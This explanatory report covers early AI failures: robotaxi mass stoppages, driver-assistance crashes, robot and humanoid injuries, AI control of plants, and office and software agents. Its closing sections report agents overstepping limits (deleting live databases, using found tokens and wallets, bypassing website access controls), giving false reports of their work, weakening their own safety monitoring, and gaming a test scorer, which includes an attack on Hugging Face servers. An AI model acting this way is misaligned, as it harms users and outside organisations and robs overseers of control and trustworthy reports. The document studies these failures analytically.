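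The Next Web calls this "correlated failure". It is new for taxis, because when one driver falls ill and blocks a lane, the other drivers carry on. But a signalling fault can already stop every train on a line, so The Next Web goes too far in arguing that conventional transport has no analogue.

Common-cause failures also make safety statistics harder to interpret. Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in San Francisco. Even if that is right, it wouldn't rule out a citywide stoppage, because such events are too rare to have much effect on an average over millions of miles. Incident databases also obscure the scale of these failures by counting many as one. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu lists Wuhan as a single incident, as it would a minor collision involving one car.

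The cars probably stopped by design. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily thought they had detected something wrong and triggered a built-in safety stop. Engineers call this a minimal-risk strategy and treat the standstill as the car's safe state. Unlike a stopped factory arm, a taxi stopped in the middle lane of an elevated road blocks traffic, and its passenger may have nowhere safe to go.

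Zhu thinks the cars should have pulled over to the roadside. If he is right that only the connection failed, their cameras, brakes and steering still worked. Lu's car did eventually leave the main carriageway, after the SOS system responded, so at least one of the cars could still move. But stopping at once may be safer if a car can't detect which part has failed, because changing lanes with faulty perception could be worse than blocking a lane.

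A designer therefore has to choose between stopping immediately and driving on a short distance, and the better choice depends partly on how many other cars are doing the same thing. One stationary taxi is a nuisance, but a hundred can close several roads and overwhelm the people meant to rescue them. TechNode's analysts suspected that the stopping mechanism didn't allow for a failure on this scale. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) describes a draft Chinese standard that would require cars to handle a lost connection by themselves. "Safe stopping" could still mean stopping in a traffic lane, unless the rules prohibit it.

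### San Francisco in the dark

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo cars stopping in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them.

Within days, Waymo published an explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, which left cars waiting at intersections. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

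Waymo had about 70 remote workers for some 3,000 cars nationwide, according to figures that came out at a city hearing in March 2026 and appear in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That is one worker for every 43 cars, which may be plenty when cars need help at different times. But if 800 cars asked at once and each check took a minute, 70 workers would need more than 11 minutes to answer them all. New requests would arrive in the meantime, some of them because the waiting cars had blocked others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote workers might have to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car as an independent case would handle these dependencies badly.

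The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and KQED gives a similar number. Both seem to have reported a count of stoppages as a count of cars. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages, but a spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area. If so, many stopped more than once. Waymo had tried to withhold the number of stoppages as a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company for it.

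At least three stalled Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. Waymo also kept the service running for a while so that riders could finish their trips, which left more cars on the streets.

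Waymo then updated its fleet to account for regional power cuts and cross intersections with failed traffic lights more decisively. But on 4 July 2026 dozens of its cars still got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). An earthquake would be a more severe test. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the December blackout knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could be a serious problem in a natural disaster.

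### The same failure in two countries

The evidence doesn't support the sharp contrast The Next Web draws between Waymo and Baidu. It concludes that an outage means inconvenience with Waymo, which has people available remotely, but entrapment with Baidu's "fully driverless" fleet. Waymo's cars also carry no driver, and its remote workers were the bottleneck in San Francisco. If Zhu is right, the cars in Wuhan depended on a connection to people and computers elsewhere, much as Waymo's did. The triggers were different, but both fleets relied on a central service that failed many cars at once.

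China and the United States have very different policies on embodied AI, yet both saw mass stoppages at nearly the same time, which counts against the idea that a country's priorities decide which failures it sees first. The amount of driverless travel explains the timing better than policy does. In December 2025 Waymo reported more than 100 million driverless miles, or about 160 million kilometres. Apollo Go had passed 220 million driverless kilometres by the time it published its results in May 2026, according to 王. With broadly similar use, similar failures should appear at around the same time. However, one event in each country is far too little to estimate a rate from, and the dates may be close by chance.

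The order is also uncertain. The San Francisco failure came 101 days before the one in Wuhan, but Smy mentions a similar Apollo Go stoppage in late 2024 that also led to a suspension, which would put China first by about a year. This is weak evidence because he gives no place, number of cars or source. An earlier American case is better documented. Wired reported in July 2022 that nearly 60 cars run by Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, had stopped in San Francisco after losing contact with a company server. On that evidence, this type of failure happened first in the United States, and the Wuhan failure was a larger case of it.

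Countries without large robotaxi fleets offer a better test. FintecDaily reports that Apollo Go began road tests in London in July 2026 with Uber and the taxi app Freenow, and plans to carry the public in 2027. If exposure matters most, Britain should have its first mass stoppage some time after its fleets grow large, regardless of the place of robots in its AI strategy. If a British fleet depended on the same servers as a Chinese one, a server failure could also cause outages in both countries.

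Some driverless-vehicle failures in this period did more physical harm than the mass stoppages. Bamboo Works reported that a December 2025 accident in Zhuzhou, involving an autonomous vehicle operated by the Chinese company Hello, put two people in hospital. Police reported no hospitalizations from the stoppage in Wuhan. But a hundred taxis stopping at once is more noticeable than a single crash, which resembles the crashes people already know.

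### Roadworks and the handover to a driver

Roadworks have caused trouble for driving software in both China and the United States. In August 2025 an Apollo Go car in Chongqing drove past barriers and warning signs into a construction pit with a passenger inside. Residents used a ladder to get her out unharmed, The Next Web reports. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Roadworks change a road's layout faster than maps are updated, and barriers, holes and temporary lanes vary a lot from one site to the next.

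The deadliest of these cases involved a car with a driver. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, a Chinese electric car, hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, and three university students died. The car was using driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises and remains responsible. According to a timeline Xiaomi released a few days later, the car was travelling at 116 km/h when it reached roadworks that had closed its side of the road. It warned of an obstacle and began to slow down, and about a second later the driver took over. The crash came two to four seconds after the warning, and the last speed Xiaomi could confirm was about 97 km/h.

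At 116 km/h a car covers 32 metres every second. Even with hard braking on a dry road, it needs about four seconds to stop, plus the driver's reaction time. The system alerted the driver when it was almost too late to act, and the driver seems to have responded quickly but still had too little time. Handing control to a human works as a safety measure only if the human has time to assess the road and act.

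American investigators found a different problem with handovers, in which drivers had time to take over but apparently weren't paying enough attention. In April 2024 the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), finished an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that covered 956 crashes up to August 2023. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. The drivers' attention may have lapsed because the system had worked well for so long. Better software can make this worse, since a driver who almost never has to intervene has less reason to watch.

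NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, into Tesla's more capable "Full Self-Driving" software, after 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, such as by running red lights. The agency's crash counts are useful for finding patterns like these, but they don't include miles driven, so they can't show whether driver assistance is more dangerous in one country than in another.

The order in which failures become public can also mislead, as it did with the first deaths linked to Autopilot. A driver in the Chinese province of Hebei died in January 2016 when his Tesla hit a road sweeper, and a driver in Florida died that May when his hit a lorry. The Florida crash became public in June and the Chinese one only in September, so for months people believed that the first such death had happened in America. Tesla said at the time that it could not tell whether Autopilot had been on in the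 Hebei crash.

### A death inside a robot cell

A fixed factory robot typically works in a cell, a space with barriers meant to keep people out while the robot moves. People are in danger when they go in to fix something.

The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces a summary by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, of a death on 29 March 2018. A 63-year-old worker entered a cell with three robots to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the robots to check that the problem was gone. The worker watched two complete cycles without incident, but stepped into one robot's area during the third. The robot came down as programmed, struck the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, the frame that holds parts in place. A probe on the jig pierced the worker's skull.

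Nothing in this account suggests that the robot malfunctioned. It did the same thing in the third cycle as in the first two, and only the person's position had changed. A learned model that recognised a person and stopped the arm might have prevented the death, but so could a simple light beam across the entrance, wired to cut the power. The summary omits what barriers or sensors guarded the cell and why they failed to stop the robot.

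Unless safeguards improve, deaths like this one will rise with the number of robots, and they can make a country with many robots look as if it has an AI problem. An investigator who wanted to learn about AI from robot injuries would first have to remove the cases in which the machine followed a fixed program, which could easily be most of them.

### Humanoids that fall on people

A humanoid robot can hurt people in ways that a fixed robot arm can't, mainly because it can fall over. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collects 126 events involving people and humanoid robots and sorts them into twelve types. The most common types are below.

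| Type of event | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robot falls onto a person | 18 | 14.3% |
| Arm or torso strikes a person | 15 | 11.9% |
| Movement caused by a perception error | 13 | 10.3% |
| Crushing or pinching during a handover | 12 | 9.5% |
| Dropped object or tool | 11 | 8.7% |
| Swinging leg hits a person | 10 | 7.9% |

These percentages aren't injury rates, because the 126 events were drawn from 48 research papers, 15 reports of industrial demonstrations and 63 online videos, apparently one from each source. Wen left out staged and purely promotional videos, and two people labelled the events with good agreement, but that doesn't make the videos representative. A fall is dramatic and easy to see on camera, whereas a robot that slowly strains somebody's wrist during a handover probably won't appear on YouTube. The difference between 18 falls and 13 perception errors could also be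 chance.

The study is a poor guide to China in particular. Wen names five robots as the leading platforms covered: Atlas, Digit, Apollo (a humanoid unrelated to Baidu's taxis), HRP-5P and TALOS. Their makers are American, Japanese and Spanish. China makes most of the world's humanoids, so the list omits the robots that factory workers are most likely to meet.

The study does describe how these accidents develop. Wen looked for warning signs before each one and found 241. Problems with balance or movement made up 29% and problems with gripping 23%, compared with 18% for perception. In a typical fall, the foot slips slightly, the torso jerks to compensate and the robot's weight shifts too far to one side, all within about 1.2 seconds. In roughly 73% of the accidents, at least two warning signs overlapped within a window of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. A person standing nearby would have little chance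 of noticing the signs and moving away.

Stopping safely is harder for a humanoid than for a taxi or a fixed arm. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its weight to stay upright, so if its power is cut when it is about to bump into someone, it may fall on them instead. Wen argues that safety methods based on emergency stops work only if halting the machine removes the danger, which is often not the case for humanoids. Six of the 126 events were mishaps during a stop or restart. Crouching or sitting down might be safer, but that takes time and working motors, and someone may be in the space the robot needs.

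Factories can limit the danger for now by giving humanoid robots narrow jobs and keeping people away from them, but this may make the robots' early safety records misleadingly good. A robot that sorts parts behind a fence has little chance of falling on anyone. Its falls would begin to endanger people when companies remove the fence.

### How many of these were misalignment?

Probably none of these failures came from a system pursuing an aim of its own. The worker's death in the robot cell was an accident, since a machine repeating a fixed program has no aims. The Xiaomi crash looks like an accident too, in which the system detected the barrier late and passed control to a person who could do little with it. The Chongqing car presumably failed to recognise what it was driving into. The Autopilot cases were accidents caused by inattentive drivers interacting badly with limited software.

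San Francisco is the closest to a borderline case. Waymo's cars waited for confirmation when unsure, as designed, and the result was something that no one at Waymo wanted. This is an accident too, though it started with a design decision rather than a broken part. Designers had written a cautious rule for a small fleet and kept it for a large one. One could call that a misspecified goal, but there is no sign that the cars were competently pursuing the result, or had even detected that they were holding up an ambulance.

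The Wuhan incident belongs in the undetermined category until Baidu or the city publishes a cause. Every explanation proposed so far involves some kind of fault, so if a cause is published, the incident will very likely be reclassified as an accident.

We can't tell from this whether robots become misaligned. Most of these machines had narrow jobs and too little ability to choose between plans to be misaligned in any interesting way. The people who recorded the failures also weren't looking for misalignment. Wen's twelve types cover falls, blows, dropped tools and faulty stops, but none describes a robot that understands what people want and does something else. If a robot had knowingly ignored an order to stop, Wen would probably have filed it as a stop/restart mishap.

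## What goes wrong first when AI controls plants and power grids?

There appears to be no public record of a serious accident caused by AI control of an industrial plant or power grid. Engineers have described smaller failures, such as drifting sensors and AI controllers that find no permitted action and hand control back. Plants have separate protective equipment that stops many failures before they become accidents, so the lack of recorded accidents is weaker evidence of AI's reliability than it seems.

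### How a control loop works

A control loop keeps some quantity, such as the level of liquid in a tank, close to a target called the setpoint. A sensor measures the level. A controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and calculates how far to open a valve, and an actuator, such as a small motor, moves the valve. Then the cycle repeats. The most common type of controller, the PID controller, reacts to how large the gap between the measurement and the setpoint is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

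If the level passes a fixed limit, a separate protective system closes the feed or cuts the heat, whatever the controller is doing, to bring the plant to its safe state. This system should have its own sensors, because a shared sensor that read too low would give both systems the same wrong reading. On a power grid, protective relays disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, but the current then moves to other lines and may overload them.

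Plants and power grids can use AI in three ways: to advise operators, who decide whether to act; to choose setpoints for ordinary controllers or, more rarely, move the valves directly; and to write or change the control code. Bad advice does harm only if an operator accepts it, and a bad setpoint may last only until the next one replaces it. A mistake in the code repeats until someone finds it, and if many plants share the code, the mistake becomes a common-cause failure.

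### Cooling Google's buildings

Google's data centres are an early example of AI moving from advice to control. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, but operators found the recommendations took too much work to carry out. By 2018 the system was applying the settings itself, as Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use and sent the best permitted ones to the data centre. At launch, a given amount of cooling took 12% less energy than before, and nine months later it took about 30% less.

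The system checked each action against the operators' list of safety limits, and the data centre's local controls then checked it again. Operators could switch the AI off at any time and return to the old rules. The designers also restricted the AI to a narrow range of conditions, which reduced the savings but made it safer.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later trial at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions earn the most reward, and here the reward was low energy use. The software chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It had to respect 59 limits on those settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings.

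The limits on readings were the harder ones, because they depended on what would happen next. Ten neural networks predicted the results of about 100,000 combinations of settings, and the spread of their predictions served as a measure of uncertainty. Where a reading had an upper limit, a combination passed only if:

average predicted reading + standard deviation of the predictions ≤ limit

For example, an average prediction of 44.7°F with a standard deviation of 0.5°F would fail a limit of 45°F (about 7°C). The software usually chose the passing combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. About 5% of the time, it tried a less certain one in order to learn.

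For three months, the AI and the existing controller ran the cooling on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept readings within their limits about as often as the existing controller did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues say their algorithm is similar to the one used there.

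### How much authority AI has now

Much of the AI now in plants and grids only advises. The German chemical company Evonik described one such system, COMPAS, in November 2026. At Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, it recommends efficient ways to separate 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from similar molecules. The operator makes the final decision. Steam use per unit of product has fallen by about 6%. In the United States, a Texas company launched AI agents in September 2026 that detect problems in chemical plants and help staff resolve them, according to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*.

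AI also mostly advises human operators on China's power grid. China Daily (2025) reports that during a typhoon in July 2025, a dispatcher in Jiaxing used an AI assistant called Qihang to handle a tripped line. The assistant raises alerts, makes phone calls and prepares work orders, while a person runs the grid. The NDRC and National Energy Administration's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025), China's plan for AI in energy, only proposes to "explore" AI in grid dispatch control. The plan goes further for smaller systems, such as industrial parks where AI would adjust air conditioning and vehicle charging automatically. In 2026 a notice from the National Energy Administration listed 51 high-value uses and invited companies to apply for pilots, so much of this work is still at an early stage.

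Companies that sell control equipment are more ambitious. At Hannover Messe, a German trade fair, the Chinese company SUPCON (2026) presented its AI as a route to fully autonomous plants. Chu, in *A Pathway to Industrial AI for Process Industry*, suggests that such models could replace some conventional control and optimisation software, though Chu founded SUPCON and so has a commercial interest in the claim. The American company Honeywell has a system that makes some decisions automatically and recommends others. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), the system's first live trial was at a petrochemical plant in Abu Dhabi, so a failure there would occur in the United Arab Emirates even though the technology is American.

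The clearest case of direct control is at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where AI sets two valves on a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes, because conventional controllers couldn't keep the liquid level steady while making the most of waste heat. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, engineers trained the AI on a simulator, and operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering them by hand. In early 2022, the AI ran the valves by itself for 35 days. Yokogawa (2023), which supplied the AI, announced the following year that the plant had adopted it permanently.

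At Yokogawa's 2026 customer conference, an ENEOS manager reported that the AI had run for more than four years without model-related problems and had cut steam use by about 40%. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's coverage of the talk. Even if the report is accurate, four years at one column is too short a record to rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a true rate of one problem every 16 months.

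China has the most detailed plans for AI in energy, but Japan has the longest documented experience of AI moving valves in a chemical plant. A count of plants that "use AI" would not show this difference. The relevant measure of exposure is how many hours AI sets the controls, which no country seems to publish.

### What the cyber agencies advise

In December 2025, agencies from the United States, Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and three other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, which includes industrial control systems. China, Japan and South Korea did not take part. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA et al., 2025) advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety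 decisions", partly because they can invent plausible but false information.

Human approval is hard to combine with fast control. A system that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and Google's operators had already found carrying out recommendations by hand too laborious. Someone approving hundreds of good decisions will probably stop checking them closely. For AI that updates control logic, CISA offers the more practical option of requiring human intervention when a safety threshold or an independent sensor indicates trouble. CISA also recommends having a way to return every AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control.

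The agencies expect more devices to come with AI that can modify the devices' controls. Errors in AI-written control code are still a predicted failure, and there is no well-documented accident caused by them.

### Bad sensors and unfamiliar conditions

Faulty sensors are the best-documented problem. Luo and colleagues found sensors that stuck at one value, jumped suddenly, drifted slowly or gave physically impossible readings. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but the team discovered some only by watching the AI closely or after the building's controls had disconnected it.

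Bad sensors also mislead ordinary controllers, but a simple control loop depends on one or two readings. This AI used 50, so an error in one could affect several decisions. Daily retraining helped the AI adapt to real changes in the equipment, but it could also teach the AI to treat slow sensor drift as normal.

Gaps in the training data caused trouble too. The existing controller had made the same choices so consistently that early versions of the AI learned to ignore their own actions when predicting energy use. Such a model can predict well while the old controller is running and still be useless for choosing actions. The researchers got better results by training only on data from the AI's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

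Emergencies are harder for an AI to learn to handle because they are rare and nobody wants to cause one to collect data. Evonik notes that historical records cover only a fraction of a plant's possible states, so its engineers simulated more than a million scenarios. Simulation helps with unusual combinations of known conditions, but it won't prepare an AI for a blocked pipe that the simulator's designers never modelled. There is therefore good reason to expect accidents from unfamiliar conditions, though this is still a prediction.

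### When an optimiser finds the edge of a limit

In one case, Luo and colleagues' software set a chiller to 47°F, although the supply water was supposed to be no warmer than 45°F. That limit applied to a master sensor on the shared supply, but the chiller followed its own sensor, which read 2°F higher. When the chiller was set to 45°F, the master sensor read 43°F, which was colder than necessary. Raising the setting to 47°F brought the master sensor to 45°F and saved energy.

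The researchers count this as an improvement, and it probably was, because they also show that some chiller sensors had drifted until technicians recalibrated them. But if the master sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been at 47°F while the official reading was 45°F. The software would have received the same readings and the same reward either way.

A limit can also be badly stated even when every sensor works. Suppose a furnace must stay below a certain temperature, but the limit applies only to a thermometer near the door. An AI rewarded for output might find a heating pattern that keeps the door cool while the far wall overheats. Technicians would later find a cracked wall and record a worn lining. The failure would look like a process fault, but it would be misalignment, because nothing in the control system broke and the AI competently pursued high output in a way its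 users did not want.

Under Shah and colleagues' test, which depends on what the system knew, the furnace case would probably count as a mistake. A controller of this kind has no model of its developers' wishes, so it cannot knowingly go against them. Engineers have to correct the limit as well as repair the wall under either definition.

Searching through many options makes this problem worse. If 20,000 of 100,000 possible settings would break a limit and the AI's predictions caught 99.9% of them, 20 would still pass. Breaking a limit often saves energy, so those 20 would tend to rank near the top. Investigators could look for this by checking which way the plant is pushed, since random sensor faults should push it in both directions, while an optimiser exploiting them should push it mostly towards higher reward.

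Exploitation that damages a plant is still only predicted, but the pressure to run plants closer to their limits is documented. Evonik says plants often run with a margin to protect product quality, and COMPAS helps operators reduce it. The ENEOS team wants to narrow the range of the liquid level in its column from 5% either side of the target to about 2%, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. A steadier process can justify a smaller margin, but a smaller margin leaves less room for sensor errors.

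### Who can still run the plant by hand?

CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. This is also a prediction, but the ENEOS column shows how it could happen. Operators there used to make an adjustment every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 a year, that the AI now makes. If the AI stops, the plant returns to its normal control system, which never managed those valves well without people, so operators would need a skill they now practise much less.

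ENEOS staff told Yokogawa that they learned new techniques by watching the AI, which sometimes moved the valves in ways they would never have considered. But those moves also made operators nervous, and during the first 35 days several phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI. Operators will find it hard to decide when to intervene if they can't tell whether an unfamiliar move is clever or faulty.

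Honeywell promotes its system partly as a way for less experienced operators to run plants as experienced ones retire. This could make routine operation safer but emergencies more dangerous. Regular practice at manual control would help, though it would reduce the savings that justified the AI.

### Why so few failures become public

Protective systems turn many potential accidents into shutdowns. Suppose an AI pushed a process into danger ten times a year and the protective system caught 99 of every 100 events. In a decade there would be 99 shutdowns and one accident. The shutdowns would provide most of the evidence about the AI, but shutdowns injure nobody and rarely make news. A country could therefore use AI widely in its plants and still notice failures of office agents first.

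Plant owners also keep their records private, both to avoid embarrassment and because attackers could use them. CISA advises owners to protect engineering documents and process measurements for the second reason. Most public accounts of AI control come from companies that sell it or from satisfied customers. Luo and colleagues are unusually open about what went wrong, but they were reporting an experiment.

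Even inside a plant, staff may record the wrong cause. If an AI changes a setpoint and a pump trips an hour later, they will probably log a pump fault. CISA recommends recording the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of human users and other machines. An investigator could then rerun the AI on the same readings. But the guidance is voluntary, and staff at a plant that doesn't follow it may never learn that the AI's change led to the trip.

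## What goes wrong first with AI agents in office and software work?

The best-known early failures of AI agents in office and software work were deleted databases, and the owners usually recovered their data from copies the agents couldn't reach. In 2026, a different kind of failure became public, mostly from testing inside the companies that build the agents, in which some agents wrote in their working notes that an action was outside their task and then took it anyway. There is no comparable evidence of misalignment from AI systems in robots, taxis and chemical plants, partly because most of them produce no written reasoning for investigators to read.

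### Credentials, tools and delegated authority

Unlike a chatbot, a software agent can act by itself. It has tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account, and credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, that give those tools access to a company's systems. It also has delegated authority, because a database or an online shop treats the agent's commands as if they came from the user. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes agent failures as failures of a whole system, which includes the model's behaviour, its access, its authority and any untrusted text it reads. The effect of a wrong command therefore depends on where the agent runs it, and one that might do nothing in a test folder might ruin a business on a live server.

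In 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro had far more authority than it needed to fix a bug. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems, and took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, cutting off customers who had never dealt with the agent.

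Users also choose how often an agent has to check in with them. A user who approves every command may catch a mistaken deletion before it happens, but after an hour away can only look for a backup. Wang and colleagues argue that changing this setting can therefore change how the same model fails on the same task.

### Deleted databases

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, recount three cases in which a coding agent deleted a live database. In July 2025 the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the app's database. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback function restored the data.

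In February 2026, an agent was moving the computer systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. It relied on an outdated record of which systems existed and deleted the live database and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found another copy a day later.

In April 2026 an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into a login problem while working on a test system. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file to delete the storage volume that held the live database and its backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, according to Wang and colleagues, which left nobody time to intervene. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own backups and then changed its system to delay deletions. A delay gives a person time to cancel the command, much as a safe state does for a factory arm.

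These cases look alike but probably had different causes. The DataTalks.Club deletion was an accident, since the agent had wrong information about what it was deleting. In the Replit case, the instruction was clear, but language models sometimes lose track of clear instructions, and there is no evidence that the agent was pursuing a goal its user didn't want. The PocketOS case is harder to classify. The agent used a token from an unrelated file, which could mean that it knowingly bypassed a limit, or only that it assumed it was allowed to use any key that worked.

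An order to stop may not work either. Wang and colleagues describe an agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw that began bulk-deleting a user's Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated commands to stop.

### Exceeding the task

Agents also do things that nobody requested. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. A volunteer who maintained a software project rejected a contribution because an AI agent had written it. The agent then looked him up and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. Wang and colleagues classify both cases as "boundary violation", the most common of the failure modes they list.

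Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that an OpenAI model spent someone else's money during a test task in June 2026. The model came across a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it, and questioned in its notes whether it had permission to use it. It then reasoned that anybody could steal the funds because the wallet's details were public, called the funds "effectively abandoned" and made a payment. OpenAI discovered this only in September.

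The egg purchase could easily be a misunderstanding, since some people who ask for cheap eggs do want to buy them. The wallet payment is better evidence of misalignment, because the model raised the question of permission on its own and then justified paying anyway.

### False reports

When an agent deletes a file but reports success, its user loses the chance to recover it. Kaya and colleagues tested how honestly agents describe damage by giving six small AI models database tasks with built-in hazards, such as an ambiguous request to clean up test data. When an agent did damage, it failed to give a usable account at least a fifth of the time, usually because it ran out of turns before it could report. Agents missed or denied the change in at least 4% of the reports they did write. Most commercial agents use far larger models, so their rates may differ.

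An agent that falsely claims code works may not be lying, because it may have never run the test or may have misread the result. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent's actions could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. METR deliberately collected bad cases, so the catalogue can't show how often agents deceive people.

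Unnoticed errors can also spread. Wang and colleagues report that Lovable's app-building agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and that this check ended up in more than 170 apps. This is the office version of a common-cause failure, in which one mistake exposes many businesses to the same intruder.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted agent failures that users had described on Reddit into 23 types, then presented them to 73 experienced users. The participants thought the more severe types would also be harder to notice. This is only their opinion, but if they are right, the first agent failures to become public will tend to be milder than the typical failure.

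### Getting around restrictions

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI started a public list of misbehaviour by its agents. By 16 October 2026 it had 19 entries, mostly from May or June, and the company didn't discover or disclose most of them until months later. In one that OpenAI rated critical, a model was trying to get hospital data from a government website. When the site refused its request, the model bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records. Forlini writes that the model had several times produced text questioning whether this was ethical. A second AI model grading the work didn't consistently flag the problem.

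Anthropic found similar behaviour in Claude. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a small Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip went to spam, but a convincing one could have wasted days of detectives' time.

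Some restrictions exist so that people can monitor the agents. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it.

Victims didn't need to be customers of these companies. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

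### Chasing a score at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. The agents were meant to work alone and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness could not be exploited.

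Agents that were stuck began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with another safety group, Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it.

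The agents could then have submitted the flags and passed. But some had read a research paper about the test, and they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. The agents spent days looking for ways to mislead it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data, but none of this improved their scores.

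METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that they were looking for solutions online. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score rather than demonstrate the ability the test was supposed to measure.

The agents also influenced one another. One stopped because its task did not cover Hugging Face's real systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Other agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of the same model can therefore behave quite differently, and a shared message board can spread one agent's bad decision to hundreds of agents.

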